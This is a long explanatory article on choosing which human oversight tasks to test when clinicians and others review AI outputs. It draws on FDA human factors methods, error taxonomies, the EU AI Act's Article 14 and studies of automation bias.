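# Choosing which human oversight tasks to test when people review AI outputs

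## What human oversight of AI outputs involves and why tests must be selective

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. For example, a doctor might approve a reply that an AI drafted, an engineer might approve an AI's code change, or an official might confirm a risk score. The person who checks, called the reviewer, is often the last safeguard before an output takes effect. Evaluators can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many get through. A reviewer's job involves too many separate checks to test them all, so evaluators have to choose which ones to test. Older safety fields, especially medical devices, already have a method for choosing.

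In an invented clinic, an AI system drafts replies to patients' messages, and a doctor approves each draft before it goes out. A 71-year-old patient writes that her knee has been sore since she worked in the garden, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The draft says yes, gives the usual dose, and advises her to take it with food and to write again if the pain lasts more than a week. For most people who ask, that would be a good answer. But her record, one click away, lists apixaban, a blood thinner that a hospital started her on three weeks ago, and taking ibuprofen with it raises her risk of serious bleeding. The doctor, who has thirty more messages waiting, reads the draft, finds nothing wrong, adds a friendly line about the garden and sends it.

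The error was a missing warning, which he could have found only by opening the record, not by reading the draft more carefully. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, says that omissions in drafted clinical notes may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is a good reason to keep reviewers even though they can still miss omissions.

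Real clinics already use such drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in a Dutch-speaking setting. They sent 919 messages and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them. Fewer than half of those messages kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. In one reply to a patient recovering from norovirus, the clinician changed the wait before sending in a stool sample from the draft's three weeks to four, and explained what might follow if the result came back high. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they used.

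Some of that rewriting is surely vigilance, but these studies commonly measure how much text changed, and an edit is weak evidence that the doctor checked the draft (the doctor in the invented clinic edited his draft too). Many of the pilots also used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and doctors may well rewrite less as drafts improve.

An oversight task is something a person must do to catch, correct or stop a bad output. Examples include comparing the draft with the patient's medicines and noticing that a message describes an emergency. Suppose the clinic identifies twelve tasks, each of which can go wrong in four ways, and wants to test each failure on a quiet morning, with a full inbox and after an interruption. That makes 144 situations. *For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a drafted note. At that pace, testing all 144 situations would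 take each doctor almost eleven hours and show how the doctor handled each one only once.

### What the reviewer sees

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, which some people do more directly than others. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient acts in real time. A designer who watches accuracy drift over many patients and eventually retrains the system acts more slowly, as does a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, considers real-time oversight the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Real-time oversight takes four main forms, and the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives examples of each failing.

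In the clinic, the doctor approves finished outputs one at a time, and the evidence for and against each is somewhere else. Between 2016 and 2019, Australian welfare staff had a similar job under Robodebt, a system that compared people's declared income with tax records and produced debt notices. The staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume.

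A reviewer who monitors a running system has to watch long stretches of ordinary behaviour and notice when something unusual happens, in time to act. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had this task but was watching a television show on her phone.

Content moderators mostly judge posts that software has flagged as ones that may be harmful, often within seconds. A harmful post that the software fails to flag never reaches a moderator, so even a perfect moderator cannot catch it.

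Finally, some people authorise large decisions. They see few cases, each with a recommendation and a supporting file, and the organisation may ask for a second signature. That signature protects people only if the person signing can refuse. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

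Gaube and colleagues list what a reviewer needs in any of these positions. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must also have the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must exist. The clinic's doctor had the information and the power to act on it but did not notice it. The moderator with the filtered queue lacks the information. A good test result for one form of oversight is therefore weak evidence about another.

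### The duty in European law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those in hiring, credit scoring and parts of public administration. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text in force since 27 July 2026, sets out five things that the system's provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

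- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

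For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

The clinic could have all five abilities in place and still send the ibuprofen reply. The doctor may have taken a course on automation bias, and he certainly had an edit button. The article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it specifies no error rate or method of proof. Spain's AI supervisory agency nevertheless interprets it as calling for a test. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) recommends building a "forced error mode" into the system to test future users' judgement and see whether they trust the system too much.

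These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

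The draft standard meant to turn Article 14's human oversight rules into technical requirements is now prEN 18229-3. Guides from 2025, including AESIA's, refer instead to prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By May 2026 that document, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. The German standards body, DIN, published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 as part of the same series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, so by the autumn it was a complete draft but not a final standard. Its table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and includes a clause titled "Testing for automation bias". A future standard may therefore call for some testing of people, as well as of documents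 and controls.

### Critical tasks, from medical devices

Makers of medical devices have faced a version of this problem for decades. A pump or a meter can work perfectly and still injure someone who uses it wrongly, and no maker can test everything users might do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to identify the user tasks that could cause serious harm and to focus the final test on them. The definitions below come from the FDA's nonbinding guidance document, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016).

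A critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user if it is done incorrectly or not at all. Harm here includes compromised medical care.

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. It must also have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and a device failure must not be the sole cause. This last condition matters for AI. The clinic's system failed by producing a bad draft, but the patient received it because a doctor approved it without looking at her record. His approval therefore counts as a use error. Calling it that does not blame him, since the fault may lie in a screen that hides the medicine list.

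A formative test takes place during design, to find problems while they are still easy to fix. It can use rough prototypes, and the company's own employees can take part. A summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, comes at the end and uses the final design and participants who represent the real users. Its purpose is to find use errors that could cause serious harm and to check whether the safety measures work. If a company skips formative testing and then discovers design flaws in its final test, the FDA considers that test formative.

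The guidance illustrates the groundwork with a hand-held blood glucose meter, which people with diabetes use to check their blood sugar. Using it takes seven steps. The user puts a test strip into the meter, pricks a finger, applies the blood to the strip, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do next. For each step, the analyst asks what errors a user might make, what could cause them and what harm would follow. A clumsy finger prick usually just means pricking again, but a user who mistakes a low reading for a high one and injects insulin because of it could die. Only the second error is an obvious one to cover in the final test.

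The FDA does not expect analysts to get this list right through analysis alone. Use errors often surprise them, so they should revise the list as people try the device, and even the final test should be able to reveal errors that nobody predicted.

Applying the method to AI takes some care. The owner of a glucose meter has to operate it properly and may reasonably believe its reading, whereas the reviewer of an AI's output is there to doubt it. Most of the reviewer's critical tasks will be judgements, which are harder to observe than a misplaced test strip. Still, the central question of which tasks could seriously hurt someone if they went wrong applies as much to the clinic's inbox as to the meter.

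### Checklists against experiments

Not everyone will want to run tests of this kind, and people disagree about whether regulators should expect them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two opposing approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm that someone has told the reviewer about the tendency to overtrust AI, that the reviewer has had adequate training, and that a stop button exists. This is quick, it fits how auditors already work, and a small firm without a compliance department could manage it.

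An auditor who relies on a checklist may certify oversight that does not work. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An auditor who asked only whether advisers could override the system would have recorded the requirement as met. Longer checklists help somewhat, but Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements endlessly, from the reviewer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

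The alternative is to measure effectiveness directly. Testers have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and record whether the reviewers detect faulty outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. Testers can also compare two designs of the same job to see which one helps reviewers catch more faulty outputs. This is expensive because it takes people trained in experimental methods, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as the AI system and the staff change.

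Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This trigger seems too weak because it would miss the dangerous case, in which a clinic clearly passes the checklist, with a trained doctor, a warning about automation bias and a working edit button, but still sends the ibuprofen reply. Potential harm is a better reason to pay for an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

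The two camps also overlap, because a checklist can include items that require measurement. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, with a disclaimer that it is not a formal compliance tool. Its items cover whether the institution tracks an error detection rate, and whether it regularly injects simulated anomalies and records how accurately and how fast its operators respond. It doesn't specify which anomalies to inject. The clinic could plant wrong doses, missing warnings, misspelt names or replies meant for another patient, but its doctors have time for only a few of these, so it has to choose which of their tasks to test.

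## Listing the reviewer's tasks and the ways each can go wrong

The clinic needs a list of tasks before it can choose which ones to test. "Check the draft" is too vague for this list because it could mean correcting the spelling or comparing the draft with the patient's medicines, and only the comparison would have caught the ibuprofen error. Task analysis avoids this problem by splitting a job into steps small enough that an analyst can ask how each one might fail.

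### Watching the work

The clinic's written procedure describes how its managers expect doctors to review drafts, but doctors may not follow it. The FDA therefore suggests contextual inquiry, in which analysts watch representative users in their usual workplace and ask them, during the work or afterwards, why they did things as they did. At the clinic, an analyst could sit beside a doctor for a morning and note when he opens a record, what he reads first and what he does after the phone rings.

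Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. The instructions described a single job, to find out whether the grades were right. Many participants went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches included looking for points the system had awarded unjustly, concentrating on borderline answers, and picking those that were easy and pleasant to grade. An analyst who had read only the instructions would have listed only one task, even though each of these approaches would miss different errors.

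Observing reviewers for only one session can also mislead. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students, at least five a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. An analyst who visited only in the first week would probably have missed these problems, and problems like these may lead people to stop checking properly.

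The analyst can structure the notes using hierarchical task analysis. Stanton and Baber explain in *Error by design* that this method divides a job into goals, the operations that achieve them, and plans, which set the order of the operations. In the clinic, the goal is to send the patient a safe reply. One doctor might read the message, open the record and then read the draft. Another may read the draft first, and the analyst should record both plans.

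The analyst can reasonably stop splitting a task into steps when a further split would reveal no new way to hurt a patient. "Check the draft" is too coarse because it can fail in several very different ways, while "move the pointer to the record tab" is finer than the clinic needs. For each step, the analyst then asks what the doctor must perceive, understand, decide and do.

| Task | Perceive | Understand | Decide | Do |
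|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the patient's message | Every symptom and question in it | What she is asking, and how urgent it is | Whether a written reply is enough | Read to the end |
| 2. Open the record | The right name and date of birth | Which parts bear on her question | How far back to look | Open her medicines, allergies and recent letters |
| 3. Compare the draft with the record | Each drug, dose and instruction | Whether the record supports it | Whether it is right for this patient | Go through the draft statement by statement |
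| 4. Notice what the draft omits | Nothing: the gap is invisible | What a safe reply would contain | Whether a missing item matters | Recall the relevant warnings or consult a list |
| 5. Choose what to do with the draft | The options on offer | What each would mean for her | Send, edit, rewrite or escalate | Settle on one |
| 6. Act on the choice | Which button is which, and whose reply is open | What the system will do next | Whether this version is final | Send the reply or pass it to a colleague |

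Task 4 is the only one that gives the doctor nothing to look at. He also cannot do it well if he skipped task 2, because he would not know that the patient takes apixaban.

### Tasks that lists often miss

An analyst who follows one draft from its arrival to its sending will find those six tasks and may stop there. Other tasks come up only when something disturbs the normal run of work. Article 14 of the AI Act names two of them, deciding not to use the system and stopping it. Researchers in Dresden, whose work EKFZ for Digital Health's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* summarises, recommend that makers define which tasks fall to people and which to the system, and provide a safe fallback for when the system fails. Somebody then has to be able to use the fallback. The clinic should add at least these six tasks:

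7. Decide whether to use a draft at all. If a patient writes that she has thought about suicide, the doctor should probably phone her, however good the draft is.
8. Write replies without the AI, at something like the usual speed, when the system is down or its drafts have become unreliable.
9. Return to an unfinished check after an interruption.
10. Correct a reply that has already gone out, for instance by ringing the patient before she takes the tablets.
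11. Report a bad draft, so that someone can find out whether other patients received the same advice.
12. Have the drafting switched off. The doctor must recognise when a run of errors is more than bad luck, and must know whom to call.

The FDA describes two methods for finding more ways a task can go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts with a task and asks how it could fail and what harm would follow. Fault tree analysis starts with the hazard and works backwards to its possible causes. If the clinic's team starts from "a patient on a blood thinner takes ibuprofen on our advice", it may realise that the hospital's letter about apixaban could reach the clinic a week late. The doctor could then read the record carefully and still find nothing wrong, so Task 2 would need a further step to check whether the record is up to date. The FDA also recommends including people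 with different expertise on these teams, such as a clinician, a design engineer and a human factors specialist, and searching complaints and incident reports about similar products.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and skipped checks

Psychologists have sorted the ways a task can go wrong by their causes. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, traces the most widely accepted scheme to Donald Norman and James Reason. A mistake is a wrong plan, even if the person carries it out well. Slips and lapses are errors in carrying out a right plan. A slip is a wrong action, such as typing the wrong number, and a lapse is usually a failure of memory. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason puts deliberate departures from a rule in a separate category, violations, which include the skipped checks that matter here.

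Norman's work, from 1981 onwards, divides slips further. In a capture error, the doctor follows a habit instead of his intention, as when he has approved thirty drafts in a row and clicks "send" on one he meant to edit. In a description error, he does the right thing to something that resembles his target, such as the record of another patient with the same surname. In a data-driven error, he responds to something in view, such as a dose in the neighbouring window, which he types by mistake. In an associative activation error, he acts on a passing thought, as when he writes "hip" because he is thinking about the last patient's hip. In a loss-of-activation error, which Reason would call a lapse, he forgets his purpose halfway through, as when he opens a record and cannot remember what he wanted from it.

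Slips often have a cause that a designer can remove. Stanton and Baber recount how Alphonse Chapanis investigated, in the 1940s, why pilots kept retracting the landing gear instead of the flaps after landing. The gear and flap switches were identical and side by side.

The next table applies Reason's four types to the clinic's first six tasks.

| Task | Slip | Lapse | Mistake | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
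| 1. Read the message | Misreads "can't" as "can" | Forgets her second question | Takes a heart attack for indigestion | Reads only the AI's draft |
| 2. Open the record | Opens a namesake's record | Means to open it after a phone call and forgets | Believes the AI has already checked her medicines | Leaves it closed to save time |
| 3. Compare the draft with the record | Reads 50 mg as 5 mg | Loses his place and misses a line | Does not know that apixaban thins the blood | Looks at allergies only, though the rule includes medicines |
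| 4. Notice what the draft omits | Jumps a line in the list of warnings | Thinks of the bleeding risk, then forgets it while fixing the greeting | Thinks that "take with food" covers the risk | Does not go through the list |
| 5. Choose what to do | Rare, since a wrong choice is usually a mistake | Plans to ask the pharmacist and forgets | Edits the wording when she needs a phone call | Decides alone when the rule requires a colleague |
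| 6. Act | Clicks "send" instead of "edit" | Corrects the reply but never sends it | Thinks that "save" also sends | Dismisses the confirmation screen unread |

The reply alone doesn't show why the doctor left the patient's record closed. He may have meant to open it and forgotten, believed that the AI had already looked at her medicines, or known the clinic's rule and ignored it because thirty people were waiting. Each cause has a different remedy. A screen that puts the medicines beside the draft would help a doctor who forgot. A doctor who misunderstood the AI needs to learn what it reads, and one who ignored the rule may need a shorter queue.

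Jens Rasmussen's three levels describe how much a person is thinking when the error occurs. Panko describes a 1974 study in which Rasmussen and a colleague watched experienced electricians find faults. Much of the time the electricians relied on practised skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When skill was not enough, they used rules from experience, such as checking first that the device was plugged in. When no rule fitted, they reasoned from their knowledge of electronics.

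A doctor clicks through the inbox by skill, approves ibuprofen for a sore knee by rule, and reasons from pharmacology only when a drug is unfamiliar. In task 3, the ibuprofen case looks like a good rule applied to the wrong patient. To reproduce it, the clinic would need a message that looks ordinary, because a strange one might make him stop and think. Panko warns that only experienced people have such rules, so medical students would be poor stand-ins for doctors in the test. Panko also warns that it is hard to tell from a finished product which level the person was working at, so the analyst has to watch and ask.

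For devices, the FDA uses a simpler division into perception, cognition and action, which draws attention to the screen as much as to the person. The doctor never perceived the medicine list because it was behind a click. If he had seen the list but failed to recognise apixaban, that would have been a failure of cognition. If he had recognised the danger and then pressed the wrong button, it would have been a failure of action.

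### Six ways to get a check wrong

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) comes from the nuclear and petrochemical industries. Harris, Stanton and colleagues describe its steps in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*. The analyst assigns each task to one of five types (action, retrieval, checking, selection or communication) and considers a fixed list of errors for that type. For each error that seems credible, the analyst records its consequences and whether a later step could correct it.

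The list for checking has six entries, and task 3 could go wrong in all of them:

- **Check omitted:** the doctor never compares the draft with the record.
- **Check incomplete:** he reads her allergies but not her medicines.
- **Check mistimed:** he reads the record after he has sent the reply.
- **Right check on the wrong object:** he goes carefully through the medicines of another patient.
- **Wrong check on the right object:** he goes through her draft for tone and spelling.
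- **Wrong check on the wrong object:** he proofreads an old version of the draft.

The doctor in the example skipped the check that mattered and made a different one. He read the draft attentively and could honestly have said that he had checked it.

SHERPA's other lists cover the remaining tasks. Opening the record is a retrieval task, in which the doctor may get none of the information he needs, only part of it, or the wrong information. When he chooses what to do with the draft, he may choose wrongly or not choose. If he passes the message to a colleague, he may forget to explain why.

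These lists describe what an observer sees when an error happens, whereas Reason's types describe its cause. A reviewer could omit a check through a lapse, a mistake or a deliberate decision to skip it. The clinic can use SHERPA to find the errors and Reason's types to decide how to test them. Two people should sort the errors separately and compare their answers, because vague categories produce arbitrary lists. Panko gives 90% agreement as the usual goal.

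A more basic objection to all these schemes is that they look for the failure in one person. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. In the clinic's case, a software company put the medicine list behind a tab, managers decided how many messages each doctor would handle, and a hospital decides how quickly to send its letters. An extra column for causes outside the doctor's control would at least record these, and some of them will be easier to fix than the doctor's attention.

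### What each type of error requires of a test

Slips and lapses are rare in any one action, so a test must include many actions to catch them. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the error rate for simple but non-trivial mental work, such as writing or calculating, at one to five errors per hundred actions. Suppose a doctor clicks the wrong button once in a hundred replies. A test with 20 replies has about an 18% chance of catching this at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a test with 200 replies has about an 87% chance.

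Error rates also depend on working conditions. Panko's 2016 paper reproduces estimates of the effect of stress that Swain and Guttman published in 1983. In tasks that involve diagnosis and keeping track of several things, moderately high stress multiplies the errors of skilled workers by five and those of novices by ten. Very low stress doubles the errors of both groups. These multipliers may not carry over to a clinic, but a test on a quiet morning with five drafts would leave little opportunity for slips and lapses. A better test would include a full inbox and a phone that rings during a check.

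Repeating a test is much less useful for detecting mistakes. A doctor who does not know that apixaban thins the blood will approve the ibuprofen draft every time he sees it. To detect that gap in his knowledge, the clinic needs a wrong draft that he could plausibly believe, because an absurd dose would mainly test whether he was paying attention.

The clinic also needs to ask him questions, since he can make a correct decision based on a wrong belief. For example, he might delete the ibuprofen advice because he dislikes painkillers in general. The FDA recommends open-ended, neutral questions when success depends on knowledge that an observer cannot see. The clinic could ask, "What would you want to know before you answered this patient?" It should avoid asking, "Did you notice that she takes a blood thinner?" because that gives away the answer. The clinic should also ask what he believes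 the AI has read, because a false belief about that could lead him not to open any records.

Skipped checks are the hardest failure to test for because reviewers may stop skipping them when they are watched. A doctor who knows he is in a test will probably open every record, so the clinic won't learn whether he does so on a normal day. Interviews may reveal more, particularly if interviewers also ask about other people. Harris and colleagues sent airline pilots a list of errors and asked which they had made and which they knew a colleague had made. Of the 46 who replied, about 20% said they had forgotten to lower the landing gear until someone reminded them, and 37% knew of somebody else who had. The gap may be due to embarrassment, or to each pilot having many colleagues. Doctors might likewise find it easier to say that "people here" send drafts without opening the record. Logs from ordinary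 working days would be better evidence than either a test or an interview.

### Whether rubber-stamping is the designer's problem

A reviewer who routinely approves outputs without examining them is rubber-stamping. Whether this belongs on the list is debatable, because the FDA excludes what it calls abnormal use. It defines this as an intentional act or omission that amounts to violative or reckless use or sabotage, and that cannot reasonably be controlled through user interface design. The FDA considers that human factors work generally cannot control such behaviour.

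The company that sells the clinic its drafting system has an obvious interest in calling rubber-stamping abnormal. But its argument has some merit, because the doctor knew the rule and broke it on purpose, and no screen can force a person to think.

However, the definition also requires that reasonable design could not have controlled the risk, and often it could have. The company could show the medicines next to the draft and show fewer drafts at a time. The FDA's list of use-related hazards includes inappropriate habits that someone anticipated and could have addressed but did not. The Robodebt staff who approved debt notices without properly checking them had this sort of habit.

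Faas, Dargasz and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a person who must approve every output is a gate, and that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". If they are right, a clinic that dismisses rubber-stamping as abnormal would exclude the failure that disables most of its other checks. Their study also gives some reason to think design can help. When they added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, the work became more stimulating, although the tutors remained unsure whether it had any effect. The Dresden researchers want over-reliance and misuse monitored and corrected after a product goes on sale, which would make little sense if no one could control them.

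The clinic should therefore treat rubber-stamping as a foreseeable use error unless someone can show that the doctors had enough time, the right information and a workable way to object. For example, it should presume use error when a doctor has thirty messages waiting and must open another tab to see the record. A doctor who has only three drafts to review and writes a script to approve them would be a fair example of abnormal use.

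### How well analysts predict errors

All of this assumes that people can predict the errors. Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, tested that assumption on a ticket machine. According to the later account in *Error by design*, they compared expert analysts' predictions with more than 300 real transactions on the London Underground. Using SHERPA, the analysts predicted 12 error types, nine of which occurred. They also used Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), which maps the states a machine can be in and marks the possible but unwanted moves between them. With TAFEI they predicted 10 error types, all of which occurred. Prediction also took far less time than observation.

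These are good results, but they come from only two analysts, both experts in the methods. Observation also did well, with the first 20 transactions revealing 90% of the error types and no new types appearing after the 75th. Watching a doctor work for a morning may therefore be as useful as a lot of brainstorming for finding common errors, but rare, fatal errors would take much longer to observe.

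Novices do less well. Stanton and Stevenage (1998) scored them with a sensitivity index, S = (H + 1 − F) / 2, where H is the share of actual errors that the analyst predicted and F is the share of non-occurring errors that the analyst predicted. A perfect analyst scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Stanton and Baber report in *Validating TAFEI* that novices using SHERPA scored between 0.73 and 0.76, roughly halfway between guessing and perfection. They wrongly predicted about 20% of the errors that did not occur. The reliability of their predictions from one occasion to the next was only 0.32 to 0.65, so the same person could produce a noticeably different list a few weeks later.

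Stanton and Baber then tested whether a structured method predicts errors better than common sense. Two groups of 36 students predicted the errors that people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. Both groups had a lecture and a video on human error, and one also had an hour's training in TAFEI. Observers had recorded 11 types of error in 75 purchases. The students with TAFEI predicted 39% of these types on average, against 25% for the others. After practising on the same machine and seeing the observers' data, the TAFEI group still predicted only 49%.

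Pooling several people's predictions produced the most encouraging result. In Harris and colleagues' study, eight engineering graduates with no aviation background used SHERPA to predict pilots' errors during an automatic landing. Together they predicted 52 of the 57 errors that the pilots reported. Their individual results varied widely. At the first attempt, one analyst predicted 83 of 104 errors and another only 38. The total is higher here evidently because the individual scores count errors in finer detail. Harris and colleagues put the validity of single analysts at about 0.6 in their text, but their table gives averages of 0.68 and 0.71 for the two attempts.

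There are two reasons to discount the pooled figure somewhat. Many items in the pilots' questionnaire came from the same task analysis that the analysts used, which made some agreement inevitable. The pooled results also include only four predicted errors that no pilot reported, while every analyst working alone had at least 27. Pooling predictions cannot reduce the number of wrong ones like this, so the four must have been counted differently.

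The clinic should therefore have several people write their lists separately before anyone combines them, and it should still expect gaps. All these studies were about operating equipment, where an error is usually a visible action such as turning the wrong knob. Most of a reviewer's errors are mental, so they should be harder to foresee. Stanton and Baber also note that TAFEI suits discrete, step-by-step tasks, and they doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully.

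### Which errors checkers catch

The list should also indicate which AI errors a careful reviewer is likely to miss. Research on people checking written and numerical work offers a rough guide. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) summarises studies of proofreaders who read every word. Panko's 2008 paper describes a study by Allwood (1984), who recorded 327 errors students made in mathematical problems and which of them the students caught themselves. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) gave each student a spreadsheet built by an earlier student and said that it might or might not be correct. The 44 spreadsheets contained 97 natural errors. The same paper reports a 2004 experiment in which Warren Anderson asked 65 people, who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, to find 15 planted errors.

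| Work being checked | Caught more often | Caught less often |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling (*Thinking is Bad*) | Misspellings that form no word: 85–95% | Misspellings that form another word: about 70% |
| Students' own mathematics (Allwood) | Errors in carrying out a step: 83% | Wrong method: 48%; higher-level mathematical errors: 25%; skipped steps: 0% |
| Spreadsheets with natural errors (Aurigemma and Panko) | Slips and lapses in entering a correct plan: 69% | Mistakes in the plan: 48% |
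| Spreadsheets with planted errors (Anderson) | A formula that leaves out a variable: 58% | A year-2000 date problem: 2% |

People catch errors of execution more often than errors of thought. Aurigemma and Panko suggest this is because an error of thought happens in the author's head and may leave no trace on the page. A formula that correctly calculates the wrong thing looks fine, unlike a mistyped number. The spelling results fit this explanation, since "ther" stands out but "love" in place of "live" does not.

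Some omissions are much harder to detect than others. Allwood's students caught none of the steps they had skipped, so these made up 9% of all errors but 29% of those left at the end. Panko (2016) likewise calls omissions especially dangerous because people so rarely detect them. Yet the error that Anderson's participants found most often was an omission, a variable missing from a formula. The most likely explanation is that anyone who read the formula and knew what belonged there could see the gap. A draft that says "take one tablet every hours" has a similar gap, and most doctors would spot it. The ibuprofen draft, however, reads as a complete and sensible answer, and the evidence that something is missing is in another window.

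Reviewers find a smaller share of errors than most people would guess. According to Panko's 2016 paper, the more than 1,000 participants in nine spreadsheet experiments found 60% of the errors on average. He estimates that a single inspector of software code finds 20% to 40%, although *Thinking is Bad* gives 40% to 60%. Experience may not help much. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors. The clinic should not assume that its senior doctors are its best checkers.

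A second reviewer would catch some of the rest, but would catch some types more often than others. Panko's 2008 paper distinguishes errors that people recognise as soon as someone points them out from errors they keep defending. When Panko and Halverson watched students building spreadsheets in teams, students often ignored a teammate who warned them about an error of the second kind. Escalating a draft to a colleague (task 5) may therefore work well for a wrong dose but badly for a disputed judgement about whether a patient needs to be seen.

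These figures are probably optimistic for the clinic in some ways. The proofreaders and spreadsheet inspectors knew their job was to look for errors, and they had no queue of patients waiting. They were also checking other people's work, which they had no particular reason to trust, while a doctor who has read two hundred good drafts from the same system has reason to trust the next one.

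## What experiments on automation bias show about missed AI errors

Psychologists have studied how trust in automated systems affects people's checking since the 1990s, first in aircraft cockpits and later in medicine. They divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

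The ibuprofen reply involves both kinds of error. The draft wrongly told the patient she could take the tablets, and nothing in it prompted the doctor to think about blood thinners. Drafts will often combine the two, because a confident answer draws attention away from whatever it leaves out. Most experiments test them separately, and the results differ enough that the clinic should test its doctors on both.

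### From cockpits to mammograms

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and students who had only their instruments outperformed those who had the computer.

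However, *Automation*, a report on the flight task, gives an average accuracy across all events of 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it. People did better with the aid when it worked and worse when it failed. An airline that looked only at the average would have called the aid a success. Because both groups faced the same events, the omission errors could be attributed to the aid rather than to a general tendency to complacency.

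In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of medical research on how often automation bias occurs, what makes it worse and what reduces it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite that review and demonstrations of the bias in the military, personnel selection, national security and public administration. They also warn that the bias is hard to prove in any particular workplace, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded. Experimenters avoid this by using cases with known answers.

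In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
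|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

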